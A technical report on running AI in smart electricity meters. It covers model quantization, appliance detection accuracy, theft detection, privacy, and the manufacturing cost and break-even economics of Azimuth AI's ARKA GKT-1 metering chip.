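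Before the model runs, software usually condenses the samples into features, such as active power and harmonics (the parts of the current at multiples of the mains frequency). Liu, Sun and Wang (2025), in *A Non-Invasive Load Monitoring Method for Edge Computing*, measured the processing time and memory this step needs on a microcontroller. Each tenth of a second of data took up to 140,000 clock cycles to process, less than 2% of those available in that time at 72 MHz. The step also needed 60 KB of flash and 125 KB of RAM, almost four times the total RAM in the Texas Instruments design.

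Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers, which would take up 200 kB for 50,000 weights. Quantization shrinks the model by replacing them with small integers. For each group of weights, the developer chooses a scale s and stores

q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ s × q

where w is the original weight and q is an integer from −127 to 127. If the weights in a group run from −0.5 to 0.5, s is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 76, which stands for 0.2992. The rounding error is never more than half a step, or about 0.002.

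The inputs x go through the same conversion. The processor can then add up products of integers and apply the two scales once at the end:

Σ w·x ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w·q_x

Many of the rounding errors cancel out, but one unusually large weight stretches the scale and makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its group. Developers therefore have to retest the model after quantization. Rare events need particular care, because a small change in a score can move it across the alarm threshold.

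### Updating a model after installation

A meter may stay in service for 15 years, during which customers will buy appliances that were not in the first AI model's training data. The utility can send a new model like any other software update, with the same signature check. PSA Certified's *GE101, GE301 Advanced Smart Electricity Meter Family* (2026) lists secure boot and secure firmware upgrades among the features of one range of meters, so the basic mechanism is already on the market.

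A careful utility would run the new model alongside the old one and compare their outputs before relying on the new one. The meter maker should also keep the model separate from the billing software, so that a faulty update cannot change the energy total.

Finding the old model's mistakes is difficult because a meter cannot check whether the load it labelled as a dishwasher was one. Someone has to collect the correct labels, usually from volunteers who let researchers put a sensor on each appliance.

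The first wave of smart meters is near retirement and meters with edge computing are arriving, according to *The electric meter is growing a brain*, a sponsored article (Hernandez, 2026). Because updates can't add memory to a meter, utilities that replace their meters now are also deciding how large a model they will be able to run in ten years.

### Identifying appliances

Appliances leave different traces in a home's total load. A kettle adds 2,000 W or more for a few minutes, while a fridge adds much less but switches on and off all day. Researchers call the task of separating these traces non-intrusive load monitoring because it doesn't require a sensor on each appliance.

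Accuracy can be high in the laboratory, where Liu and colleagues reported 95% overall in tests with a laptop, a refrigerator, a washing machine, a hair dryer and an incandescent lamp. Accuracy was above 97.5% when one appliance ran alone and 92% when the laptop and refrigerator ran together. The team took about 6,600 samples a second and collected 10,000 sets of data for each appliance, using 70% for training and 20% for testing. They ran the finished model on a microcontroller with 2 MB of flash and 1 MB of RAM.

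The experiment shows that a chip of this size can do the computing. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy in ordinary homes, because the model had only five appliances to choose from and had trained on those same five machines. A real home has dozens of appliances, and the model would have trained on few of them, if any.

*Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026) tested how much this matters. It used data from 20 British households, with a power reading about every 8 seconds for roughly two years, to compare 270 combinations of model, input features and methods for handling rare events. One test used data from every home for both training and testing, while the other tested the models on homes they had not trained on.

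The study scores models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of "on" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the appliance's true "on" time that the model finds. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a perfect model scores 1. The table shows the configuration that did best for each appliance in the first test.

| Appliance | F1, homes in the training data | F1, unseen homes | Precision, unseen homes | Recall, unseen homes |
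|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.556 | 0.474 | 38% | 69% |
| Washing machine | 0.532 | 0.474 | 62% | 39% |
| Dishwasher | 0.512 | 0.224 | 46% | 16% |
| Kettle | 0.570 | 0.421 | 51% | 37% |
| Microwave | 0.324 | 0.224 | 20% | 28% |

The average F1 score, weighted by how often each appliance was on, fell from 0.548 to 0.447. That average mostly reflects the fridge. The unweighted average over the five appliances fell further, from 0.499 to 0.363.

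Ombiro's results also show why accuracy alone can mislead. In the first test, the kettle model was right 99.6% of the time, but it detected only 45% of the time that a kettle was on. Kettles in the data were on just 0.62% of the time, so a model that always output "off" would have been 99.4% accurate.

Homes differ in ways that a model may fail to anticipate. *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* (2026) points to appliance brands, people's habits and the other appliances running at the same time. In Ombiro's unseen-home tests, the choice of test homes accounted for about six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice among seven models. After Ombiro set its decision threshold on homes held back from training, a small neural network reached a weighted score of 0.496, somewhat better than the models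 in the table. That score is still too low for a product that tells customers exactly when each appliance ran.

### Appliance analysis on a utility's servers

The French electricity company EDF already estimates appliance consumption centrally, for far more customers than any of these experiments covered. *NILMFormer* (Petralia and Charpentier, 2025) describes the model behind the service. The service runs a separate neural network for each type of appliance on half-hourly readings from about 3.6 million consenting customers. Six rented servers process all the readings once a week in about 11 hours.

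Each server has 32 virtual processors, so a weekly run takes about 2,100 processor-hours, or roughly two processor-seconds per customer. If a server costs $2 an hour, a year of weekly runs costs about $6,900, or 0.2 cents per customer. That excludes staff, data storage and the customer app, but a system with AI in the meters would need most of those too. Adding a few cents of memory to each meter would cost more than many years of this computing.

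Accuracy depends heavily on the appliance. Petralia and Charpentier measure it with a matching ratio, which adds up the smaller of the true and estimated power at each moment and divides that total by the sum of the larger values. An estimate of 1,000 W for a true load of 2,000 W scores 0.5. In homes outside the training data with the same window length, the model scored 0.69 for water heaters from 10-minute readings and 0.62 for electric car chargers from half-hour readings. The car charger data came from only 24 homes. For a combined group of dishwashers, washing machines and dryers, the model scored 0.21 from 10-minute readings.

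Faster readings do not always solve this. With one reading a minute from the British homes, the model scored 0.52 for kettles but only 0.11 for microwaves. Sampling the waveform thousands of times a second should help more, because it shows the shape of the current as well as its size. Liu and colleagues' laboratory results are consistent with that, but a convincing test would need many homes that were not in the training data.

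Central analysis covers the loads that matter most to a bill, such as heating, hot water and cars. Customers also seem interested in the appliance feature, which was involved in 6.2 million of the 7 million visits to EDF's mobile app in the last quarter of 2024.

One argument for running AI inside the meter is that immediate feedback saves more energy than a weekly summary. Liu and colleagues cite savings of 5% to 20% for local systems and 0% to 10% for cloud systems. These ranges overlap, and the benefit comes from prompt feedback, which a meter could also provide by sending power readings to a phone every few seconds.

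Servers can also run much larger models. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025), general-purpose language models identified appliances in an unseen American home from written descriptions based on two other homes. They handled British data, including kettles, after the researchers changed the descriptions. Such models are thousands of times too large for a meter chip. As they improve, a utility can adopt them on its servers without replacing any meters.

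### Detecting theft

A theft detector has to find a small minority of customers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 customers are stealing electricity, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of honest customers. It flags 80 thieves and 198 honest customers, so 71% of the customers it flags are innocent. An inspector should therefore check each case before the utility accuses anyone or cuts off the supply.

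Reena Suri of the India Smart Grid Forum, an industry think tank, reports in *AI-Powered AT&C Loss Monitoring* (2026) that Indian distribution utilities lost 16.12% of their power in the 2024 financial year to technical losses, theft, billing errors and unpaid bills. At one unnamed utility, an AI system analysed smart-meter readings and flagged more than 136 possible cases of theft or lost revenue, and field teams checked all of them. Suri gives a "validation accuracy" of 51% for meter bypass and night-time theft, which probably means that inspectors confirmed about half of those cases. The utility booked 41% of the flagged theft cases.

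Those rates are useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but they don't show how much theft the system missed or how well inspectors would have done without it. The system used ordinary interval readings and no additional hardware, so its results favour central analysis.

An AI model inside a customer's meter cannot detect theft that bypasses the meter, such as when someone hooks a wire onto the overhead line. The utility can find this loss by comparing the energy that leaves a transformer with the total recorded by the meters downstream. After an allowance for energy lost as heat in the wires, the difference is energy that nobody is paying for.

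That comparison requires accurate records of which customers each transformer serves. In a pilot with 52,954 meters, the Forum and its member Impresa.AI could match only two thirds to a transformer, and found that 27% of the transformer location records were outdated or wrong. *From Meters to Machine Learning* (Subramaniam, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of utilities in the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha. Sound digital infrastructure, compatible data and in-house skills will determine whether AI delivers results at scale, and a faster meter chip would not provide any of them.

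The meter can detect theft when a thief bypasses only part of it, because the live and neutral currents then differ. Ordinary metering chips can already check for this difference. A small model could reduce false alarms from faulty wiring, but that would improve an existing function.

### Finding failing connections

A loose or corroded joint in the supply has a higher resistance, so it gets hot and lowers the voltage at the home. If a healthy supply has a resistance of 0.2 ohms and a bad joint adds 0.3 ohms, switching on a 10 A kettle lowers the voltage by 5 V instead of 2 V, and the joint gives off 30 W of heat. At 40 A it would give off 480 W, enough to start a fire.

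The meter can estimate the resistance from the change in voltage ΔV and the change in current ΔI when an appliance switches on:

R ≈ −ΔV / ΔI

The measurement takes about a second, so the grid's own voltage has little time to change. Quarter-hour averages hide most of the effect. A kettle that runs for three minutes averages 2 A over the quarter-hour, so the bad joint lowers the average voltage by only 0.6 V, which is often less than the ordinary variation in grid voltage.

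A server could find many bad joints by comparing months of voltage readings from neighbouring homes, if the utility collects voltage as well as energy. The meter can report them sooner and also catch faults that come and go. This is one of the best reasons to do more computing in the meter, although the calculation is so simple that it hardly needs AI.

A neural network is more useful for detecting when a joint has begun to spark. Sparks cause brief, irregular distortions in the current, and some motors and dimmer switches cause similar ones. These distortions are visible only in the waveform, so the meter has to analyse it or at least decide which fragments to send. False alarms would be expensive, since each could mean a visit by a repair crew. At one false alarm per meter every ten years, a utility with a million meters would make about 270 needless visits a day.

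The grid software company Utilidata has worked with NVIDIA on a more ambitious version. *Light Me Up* (Gomez, undated), an NVIDIA article from early in the project, describes meters that take tens of thousands of measurements a second. Marissa Hummon, Utilidata's chief technology officer, said a tree branch can affect the electrical waveform, and detecting this could help predict an outage. The article describes plans and gives no figures for accuracy or false alarms.

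Utilidata's chip uses Jetson, NVIDIA's platform for running AI on devices such as robots. Jetson modules typically draw several watts, far more than a small microcontroller. At 5 W, a module in a meter would use about 44 kWh a year. Azimuth's ARKA GKT-1 appears to be a much smaller and cheaper kind of chip, so an application that runs on Jetson may not run on it.

### Forecasting and controlling local load

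Utilities forecast demand to buy power and avoid overloading equipment. A single home is hard to predict because one person cooking or charging a car changes most of the load. These surprises partly cancel out across many homes. If the typical error for one home is 50% and the errors are independent, the error for a group of 100 homes is 50%/√100, or 5%. Errors with a shared cause, such as a cold evening, do not cancel out, but a central forecaster can account for the weather. Most forecasting is therefore better suited to a server than to a meter.

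Central analysis can also find demand that customers might move to another time. Suri reports that in another Indian pilot, the Forum and Impresa.AI broke down the consumption of 39,298 homes and estimated that 13.6 MW of load could shift, or about 350 W per home. The pilot did not test whether customers would change their habits.

Controlling equipment is different because the response may have to be fast. A transformer might be able to supply 50 kW to ten homes, each using 2 kW in the evening. If five of the homes also charge cars at 7 kW each, the total reaches 55 kW. Each of those five meters measures only its own home's 9 kW, so it cannot detect the overload. A server or a device at the transformer has to add up the loads.

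A meter can act on its own by measuring the local voltage and signaling the charger to slow down when the voltage drops below a set level. This works even when the communication network has failed, but homes at the far end of the line usually have the lowest voltage, so their chargers would have to slow down most often. A sensible design would let a server set fair limits and use the meter's rule as a backup.

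Transformers take time to overheat, and a 10% overload for a few minutes usually does little harm, so a server that receives readings every few minutes can handle much of this work. The case for local control is strongest where voltage changes within seconds or the network is unreliable, though a simple rule may again be enough.

### Privacy

Detailed electricity readings show when people are at home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. In 2018 a US appeals court held that a city utility's collection of readings every 15 minutes was a search under the Constitution, though a reasonable one. Waveforms can reveal more than these readings, possibly including the use of a medical device.

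Liu and colleagues argue that processing data locally lowers the risk of leaks from a central system. That is true if the raw samples stay in the meter and the utility receives only what it needs, such as a warning about a bad connection. It is much less true for appliance identification. A list of when a household used its shower, oven and television may be more revealing than the readings it came from, because it needs no further analysis.

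The customer also has to trust whoever controls the software. A utility that can update the meter's model can later install one that reports more data. Secure boot confirms that an authorised company signed the update, but not that the customer agreed to it. A utility could protect customers better by showing appliance results only on the customer's device and by publishing a list of everything the meter sends.

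Central analysis can also respect customers' wishes. EDF, for example, runs its appliance service only for customers who have consented. Local processing makes it harder for developers to correct their models, because they need examples from real homes. If no detailed data leaves the meter, they have to rely on volunteers, who may not be typical of all customers.

### What is known about AI on the ARKA GKT-1

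Azimuth AI calls its products custom edge-AI chips and says they enable "intelligent decision-making at the edge". The launch text in TimesTech's *Azimuth AI & Cyient Semiconductors Launch India’s First-Generation IP Powered Silicon Chip* promises "real-time intelligence" with very low power consumption. Neither text mentions an AI model, a benchmark result or a neural accelerator, which is a circuit built specifically for multiply-adds.

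The ARKA GKT-1 could run AI without an accelerator. If its several processor cores have enough memory, they might handle a small model as the microcontroller in Liu and colleagues' experiment did. By that standard, Microchip's metering chip could also run edge AI, so the label doesn't distinguish Azimuth's chip. The launch text calls the architecture "Software-Defined Silicon", which suggests that software can change some of the chip's functions after manufacture. That would suit a meter that receives new models, but Azimuth has not explained the term in technical detail.

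Azimuth AI claims up to ten times the performance of general-purpose chips. If that applies to AI, a tenfold gain would cut the 10 ms model's run time to 1 ms. This would make little difference if the model runs once a second, but it would free most of the processor if the model has to run on every mains cycle. It might also save energy.

Azimuth could support its claim by publishing the chip's results on MLPerf Tiny, a public set of tests that measures the speed and energy use of AI on small processors. A meter maker would also want to know the false-alarm rate of a specific application, measured in homes that supplied no training data.

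## Deciding whether a custom chip is worth its cost

A meter maker can use a custom chip, a standard metering SoC, or a general-purpose microcontroller (a small processor with memory and data ports) paired with a separate measurement chip. A custom chip can cost the least to make, but designing it costs millions of dollars. Whether that spending pays off depends mainly on how many meters will contain the chip.

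The ARKA GKT-1 falls between the last two options. Azimuth AI developed the chip, its first SoC, for one OEM, so it is a custom chip for that company. Azimuth now also offers it to other meter makers, which did not specify the chip and do not pay for its design in advance. For them, it is much like a standard metering SoC from a new supplier.

### Three ways to build a meter

| | Microcontroller and measurement chip | Standard metering SoC | Chip designed for one meter maker |
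|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Two | One | One, which may also replace smaller parts |
| Power | Highest, since two chips run and exchange data | Lower | Lowest, if the designers leave out unused circuits |
| Price per meter | Usually highest | Middle | Lowest at high volume |
| Design cost for the meter maker | Board and software | Board and software | Board, software and millions of dollars for the chip |
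| Time before the chip is available | None | None | About three years |
| Flexibility | Can change either chip separately | Can choose another chip in the same family | Only software can change after tape-out |
| Dependence on one supplier | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |

Cyient's Bodanapu estimated in Asianet Newsable's *Cyient, Azimuth AI launch India's first indigenously designed power chip* that a project takes three years from its start to commercial sale, and said Cyient wanted to shorten that considerably. A meter maker that chose a standard chip at the start of those three years could have been selling meters for a year or two by the end. It would also have more freedom to respond if a utility changed its requirements, because a custom chip's circuits can't be changed once the design goes to the factory.

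Standard chips have design costs too, but the supplier spreads them over all its customers. A $17 million design adds 17 cents to the cost of each chip if the supplier sells 100 million, $1.70 if it sells 10 million and $17 if it sells one million. A meter maker with modest sales would therefore struggle to justify designing its own chip, even one that fitted its meter perfectly.

A meter maker that buys the ARKA GKT-1 avoids that cost but still has to pay to switch. Suppose the chip costs 40 cents more than its current one but replaces 70 cents' worth of other parts, saving 30 cents a meter. If a new circuit board, new software, calibration and approval tests cost $500,000, the meter maker has to sell about 1.7 million meters to break even on the switch.

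Azimuth says its SoCs "reduce system cost", and one of its 2024 investors, quoted by VCAonline, praised the "significant cost advantages" it gives customers, but neither gave an amount. A convincing comparison would list the price of every part on two complete meter boards, one with the ARKA GKT-1 and one with a named competing chip, at the same order quantity.

An Indian meter maker that needs more local content might accept the chip even if it saves no money. Sridevi Badiga, Azimuth's co-founder, told Das that the chip should give customers local value addition of 20% to 30%.

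Switching back could also be expensive. The Microchip, NXP and Texas Instruments designs all use Arm Cortex-M processors, so a meter maker can reuse much of its software when switching between them. Azimuth describes its processors only as "multi core custom computing". If they use their own instruction set, customers will have to rewrite more of their software to switch to another supplier. Before choosing the chip, a careful buyer would keep a second meter design based on another supplier's part, or negotiate the right to order chips directly from the factory if Azimuth closed.

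### What "Software-Defined Silicon" might mean

Azimuth's main argument for its chip's flexibility is that it uses a "Software-Defined Silicon" architecture. The funding announcement credits this architecture with high integration, flexibility and energy efficiency, and elsewhere calls Software-Defined Silicon a strategy. The launch text in TimesTech calls the result "flexible" and "future-ready". Azimuth has not published a technical definition of the architecture that is supposed to produce these benefits.

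Azimuth most likely means that it makes one chip with several processors and adjustable analog circuits, and uses different software to adapt it to electricity meters, battery packs or factory equipment. That would fit the long list of markets in the launch text. The chip would then differ from existing chips only in degree, since software already sets the amplifiers in NXP's metering chips and determines what any microcontroller does.

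A more ambitious design would let software rewire some of the chip's digital circuits, as in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). A utility could then, for example, add a faster circuit for a new encryption method to an installed meter. Rewirable circuits take up much more space and use more power than fixed ones, so they are an unlikely choice for most of a cheap, low-power meter chip. The phrase could also mean that Azimuth's engineers write the software first and then design circuits to suit it, in which case the finished chip might be no more flexible than any other.

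Other companies have used the same words for quite different things:

- Intel used "Software Defined Silicon" for a scheme that it later renamed Intel On Demand. Buyers of some of its server processors can pay to activate circuits that are already on the chip, such as accelerators for encryption and data compression.
- EdgeQ, which makes chips for 5G base stations, has a similar business model. Customers pay only for the features they use, and the company switches on more of them over the air, according to Threshold Ventures' *Democratizing 5G*.
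- The British company XMOS used the phrase in the late 2000s for multi-core processors whose software did jobs that normally need dedicated circuits, such as running a data port.
- Utilidata and NVIDIA called their Jetson-based product a "software-defined smart grid chip". As AIwire (2021) described it, a separate utility-grade device samples the grid's voltage for the Jetson module. Outside developers would be able to write applications for it.

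XMOS's meaning is closest to Azimuth's mention of multi-core computing. Azimuth has published nothing suggesting that customers would pay to unlock features, although its chip could support this.

The Utilidata product is also a version of the first option in the table, with a very powerful general-purpose computer beside a separate measurement device. It suits a utility that does not yet know which AI applications it will want. A custom chip is a better choice when the work is well understood and unlikely to change, which is much more true of energy measurement than of AI. To show that its architecture gives customers both advantages, Azimuth would have to specify which circuits software can change, whether it can change them after installation, and how much chip area and power this flexibility requires.

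### The claim of ten times the performance

Azimuth claimed "up to 10× performance improvement over existing general-purpose integrated chips" but did not specify the chip, task or measure of performance behind the comparison. In the same sentence, it promised enhanced security and higher reliability, also without a baseline. Nobody could yet have measured the chip's reliability in service in January 2026, because it had not reached volume production.

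Similar promises date from the seed round, when the SoC was still in development. Vishwakarma reported in *Azimuth AI specializing in custom silicon products raises funding* that it would bring "unparalleled performance" and better efficiency than existing products. By January 2026, Azimuth had working chips and could have measured the tenfold figure, but the figure might also have come from a simulation.

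A tenfold gain is quite possible for a narrow task. A circuit that completes 16 multiply-adds per clock cycle is up to 16 times as fast at neural networks as a processor that completes one at the same clock speed. Existing metering chips already differ by about a factor of ten. Microchip's application processor has four times the clock speed of NXP's KM1x. It can also do two 16-bit multiply-adds at once, which the KM1x's simpler Cortex-M0+ cannot, so the gap could reach a factor of eight or more. Azimuth's chip could therefore be ten times as fast as the KM1x but only slightly faster than Microchip's.

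The words "up to" matter as well, because a gain on one task may do little for the whole job. If a fraction f of a processor's work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

When AI takes up half the processor's time, speeding up the AI work tenfold makes the whole workload only 1.8 times faster. Even when AI takes up 90% of the time, the whole workload becomes only 5.3 times faster. The measurement work gains almost nothing from a faster processor, because samples arrive at a fixed 4,000 per second and the processor would just be idle for longer between them.

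A chip's gain in speed can also differ from its gain in energy efficiency. Suppose an existing chip draws 30 milliwatts for 10 milliseconds to run a model, and a new chip draws 60 milliwatts for 1 millisecond. The new chip is ten times faster and uses a fifth of the energy, 0.06 millijoules instead of 0.3. If it ran the model once a second, it would save about 2 watt-hours a year. If it ran the model on every cycle of a 50 Hz supply, it would save about 0.1 kWh a year, worth a cent or two. Low power is valuable in gas and water meters, which depend on batteries for years. In an electricity meter, a faster chip is more valuable for the larger models it can run than for the energy it saves.

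A fair test would compare the ARKA GKT-1 with Microchip's chip, since both put everything on one piece of silicon. It could have two parts:

1. Both chips measure a single-phase supply from 20 mA to 60 A, at power factors of 1 and 0.5. Each must stay within the same accuracy class throughout. The testers measure the energy each chip uses in an hour, including its analog front end.
2. Both chips run an AI model on the same recorded waveforms, from homes that supplied no training data. They must reach the same F1 score, so neither can gain speed by using a smaller, less accurate model. The testers measure the time and energy for each result.

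The testers would publish the clock speeds, temperatures and software versions, along with both the typical and best results. A meter maker with samples of both chips could do this in a few weeks. If the ARKA GKT-1 took a tenth of the time in the second part, the claim would be true for that model's speed. If it took half the time, it might still be a good chip, but Azimuth would need another example to support its claim.

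### What each chip costs to make

A factory makes hundreds or thousands of chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer and then cuts them apart. Each separate piece is a die. The factory charges by the wafer, so the cost of a die depends on how many fit. For a wafer of radius r and a die of area A, the number is approximately

πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A modern wafer has a radius of 150 mm. The size of the ARKA GKT-1 is unpublished, but 10 mm² is a reasonable assumption for a chip of this kind. That gives 7,069 − 211, or about 6,860 dies. Leaving narrow lanes for the saw would reduce this to roughly 6,500.

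Some dies will not work. If defects land at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is e^(−AD). At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 95% of 10 mm² dies have no defects, compared with 61% of 100 mm² dies. A metering chip can also fail because its analog circuits are not accurate enough, so the estimates below assume that 90% of 6,860 dies, or about 6,170, are good.

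Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, seldom publish prices for a particular process, but the Taiwanese foundry UMC reports enough to calculate an average across everything it makes. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in NT$74.24 billion and shipped the equivalent of 1.212 million 300 mm wafers (黃, 2026, *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產*). That is about NT$61,000 a wafer, or $2,000 at 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. A year earlier, the average price was $1,843 (AI Gossip, 2025, *UMC 3Q25*).

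A small customer would probably pay more than the average for a 40 nm wafer, especially one with flash memory, which takes extra manufacturing steps. The table uses UMC's approximate average and two higher prices.

| Die area | Good dies per wafer | Cost per die at $2,000 a wafer | At $2,500 | At $3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm² | 12,460 | 16 cents | 20 cents | 28 cents |
| 10 mm² | 6,170 | 32 cents | 41 cents | 57 cents |
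| 20 mm² | 3,050 | 66 cents | 82 cents | $1.15 |

Each die then needs a plastic package with metal contacts, and a test. If the package costs 25 cents and the test costs 15 cents (about five seconds on a machine that costs $100 an hour), a chip with a 41-cent die costs about 80 cents. Royalties on licensed circuits, freight and chips that fail the final test would add a few cents. On these assumptions, packaging and testing cost about as much as the silicon, so halving the size of the die would lower the total by only a quarter.

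Cyient Semiconductors presumably also charges for its turnkey work, which includes managing the factory and the packaging and testing companies, so Azimuth would pay more than 80 cents.

Wafers are also becoming more expensive. The research firm TrendForce found that foundry prices rose an average of 5% to 15% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and that packaging and testing companies raised their prices too. Chen (2026) reports in *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027* that UMC's chief executive expects the company's average price to rise about another 10% in 2027. The largest foundry, TSMC, has told several chip designers that it will charge more for older processes from January 2027, according to Taiwanese media reports collected in TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026).

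A 10% increase in the price of a $2,500 wafer adds only 4 cents to the cost of a 10 mm² die. Three such increases in a row add 13 cents, a serious loss for a company that hopes to earn $1 on each chip and has agreed on a fixed price with its customers.

Azimuth has little power to negotiate. Five million chips a year would need about 810 wafers, or one in every 6,000 that UMC ships. TrendForce's *UMC Set to Hike Prices in 2H26* (2026) links UMC's prices partly to long-term deals, which favour customers who can promise large orders. Cyient Semiconductors may be able to help by combining Azimuth's orders with those of its other customers. Evertiq's *Cyient secures $10 million investment from GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that the foundry invested in Cyient in November 2026, partly to make Cyient's long-term wafer supply more secure. Azimuth has not named the factory that makes the ARKA GKT-1,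 and the deal will do little for this chip if GlobalFoundries does not make it.

### Why 40 nm suits a meter chip

A more advanced process fits more transistors into each square millimetre, but its wafers cost more. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates 2020 prices of $3,984 for a 16/12 nm wafer, $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. SemiWiki explains that these figures come from a model based on TSMC's accounts, not from price lists. Each estimated price is about four times the cost of the equipment used up in making the wafer, so the estimates are only a rough guide to what customers paid.

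For a large graphics processor, the extra cost can be worth it. CSET estimates that the cost of such a chip falls from $331 at 16/12 nm to $233 at 7 nm, because almost the whole design shrinks. Much of a meter chip doesn't shrink, because its analog circuits need a certain size to keep noise low and its connection pads have to be large enough for wires.

Suppose 6 mm² of a 10 mm² meter chip cannot shrink and the remaining 4 mm² is digital. The table shows how the cost of a good die changes in more advanced processes, using CSET's prices, the assumed $2,500 for 40 nm, and the same 90% yield.

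| Process | Digital area | Total area | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 4 mm² | 10 mm² | 41 cents |
| 16/12 nm | 0.8 mm² | 6.8 mm² | 44 cents |
| 7 nm | 0.2 mm² | 6.2 mm² | 93 cents |
| 5 nm | 0.1 mm² | 6.1 mm² | $1.67 |

Moving to 16/12 nm would not make each chip cheaper, and the engineering and masks (the patterns the factory uses to print the circuits) would cost much more. Factories also have great difficulty building ordinary flash memory into processes smaller than about 28 nm, so a more advanced meter chip would need a newer type of memory or a separate flash chip.

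On the older 65 nm process, the digital circuits would take up about 2.6 times the area they do at 40 nm, and the die would grow to almost 17 mm². A 65 nm wafer would have to be 40% cheaper than a 40 nm wafer to give the same cost per die. A simple meter chip with little memory could still do well at 65 nm or above, but the case for 40 nm gets stronger as Azimuth includes more processing and memory for AI and security.

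The supply of 40 nm chips is reasonably good for now. UMC earned about 17% of its revenue from the 40 nm process in the third quarter of 2025, and TrendForce describes plans for a new factory line that would make 55,000 wafers a month for 40 nm and 28 nm chips. One month's output could hold more than 300 million dies of 10 mm².

The longer term is less certain. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis by the research firm IDC, concludes that price competition in older processes is ending. TSMC is cutting its capacity for these processes over the next one to three years, and I-Connect007 reports that customers are turning to other foundries as a result. Moving a finished chip is slow because each foundry's 40 nm process is slightly different. Azimuth would have to adapt its analog circuits, buy new masks and repeat qualification. A utility that expects to buy the same meter for ten years should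 therefore ask how long the current foundry has promised to keep making the chip.

### How many chips Azimuth has to sell

A design pays for itself when the total gross margin, the price of each chip minus the cost of making it, equals the design cost. With a design cost F, a price p and a manufacturing cost c, the break-even number of chips is

F / (p − c)

The only public figure for F is the ₹150 crore (about $17 million) that Mint reported for the project. If each chip costs 80 cents to manufacture and sells for $1.80, the margin is $1 and the project breaks even at 17 million chips. That would be roughly 7% of the 250 million or so smart meters India plans to install. These prices and volumes are assumptions, as Azimuth has published neither.

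| Gross margin per chip | Chips to recover $17 million | Years at 2 million a year | Years at 5 million a year | Years at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 34 million | 17 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| $1 | 17 million | 8.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| $2 | 8.5 million | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| $3 | 5.7 million | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The $17 million probably includes spending by Cyient Semiconductors, so the margin in the table is what the two companies earn together. If Cyient Semiconductors keeps 20 cents of each dollar, Azimuth recovers its share of the cost more slowly.

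Competitors can raise Azimuth's break-even volume by lowering their prices. A large chip company that has already recovered its design cost can profit at any price above manufacturing cost. If it cut the price of its metering chip by 30 cents and Azimuth had to match the cut, a $1 margin would fall to 70 cents and break-even would rise from 17 million chips to 24 million. Azimuth can avoid some of this pressure if its chip replaces other parts or does something customers want and cannot get elsewhere, so the vague claims about performance matter commercially.

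A meter maker considering its own chip can use the same formula, with the saving per meter in place of the margin. If a standard SoC costs $2.50 and a custom chip would cost 90 cents, including a contractor's fee, the saving is $1.60 and a $17 million design pays off after 10.6 million meters. Only a few of the world's largest meter makers sell that many meters of one design before it becomes outdated.

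A simple break-even calculation also leaves out the return investors expect on their money, and they pay for most of the design before the first sale. Suppose they want 15% a year, spend the $17 million an average of 18 months before sales begin, and then earn $5 million a year from five million chips. They would need about seven years of sales, instead of 3.4, to recover their money with that return, and the break-even quantity would double to about 35 million chips.

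Azimuth's running costs raise the number further. It lost just under $5 million in the year to March 2026, according to the estimate based on Cyient's accounts. Some of that spending was on developing the ARKA GKT-1 and should stop when the chip is finished, but the company will still need engineers to support customers and design its next product. If it keeps spending $5 million a year and earns $1 a chip, the first five million chips it sells each year will only cover its expenses. If it sold ten million a year, it would recover the $17 million in 3.4 years.

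## Taking the chip from first silicon to volume production

Azimuth AI cannot start to recover the cost of the ARKA GKT-1 until meter makers buy it in volume. By January 2026 the company had chips that customers could test, but it still had to complete several of the steps below. The times are rough industry norms for a chip that combines analog and digital circuits on an established process, and some steps overlap.

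| Step | What passing looks like | Usual time | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up of first samples | The chip starts, runs code and measures a known signal | 2–8 weeks | Excessive current, or a circuit that does not respond |
| Characterization | Every specification holds across temperature and voltage | 2–4 months | Drift or noise at the extremes |
| Correction and second tape-out, if needed | New samples without the fault | 4–9 months | The fault remains, or the fix causes another |
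| Qualification | No failures in a fixed set of stress tests | 4–6 months | Chips that stop working or drift out of specification |
| Integration into a meter | A prototype measures, communicates and disconnects correctly | 3–9 months | Interference, lost data or unstable calibration |
| Meter approval | Passing test reports and a certification licence | 2–4 months | A failed test, then a redesigned board |
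| Field pilot | Correct bills and steady communication for months | 3–12 months | Meters that reset or drop off the network |
| Production ramp | Steady yield and few returns at full volume | 3–9 months | Falling yield, late deliveries or clusters of returns |

### From first samples to a final design

A foundry usually needs about three months to turn a finished design into wafers, and packaging adds a few weeks. When the samples arrive, engineers raise the supply voltage slowly and watch the current, because a chip with a short circuit draws far too much. They then check the clock, load a small test program and try each circuit in turn.

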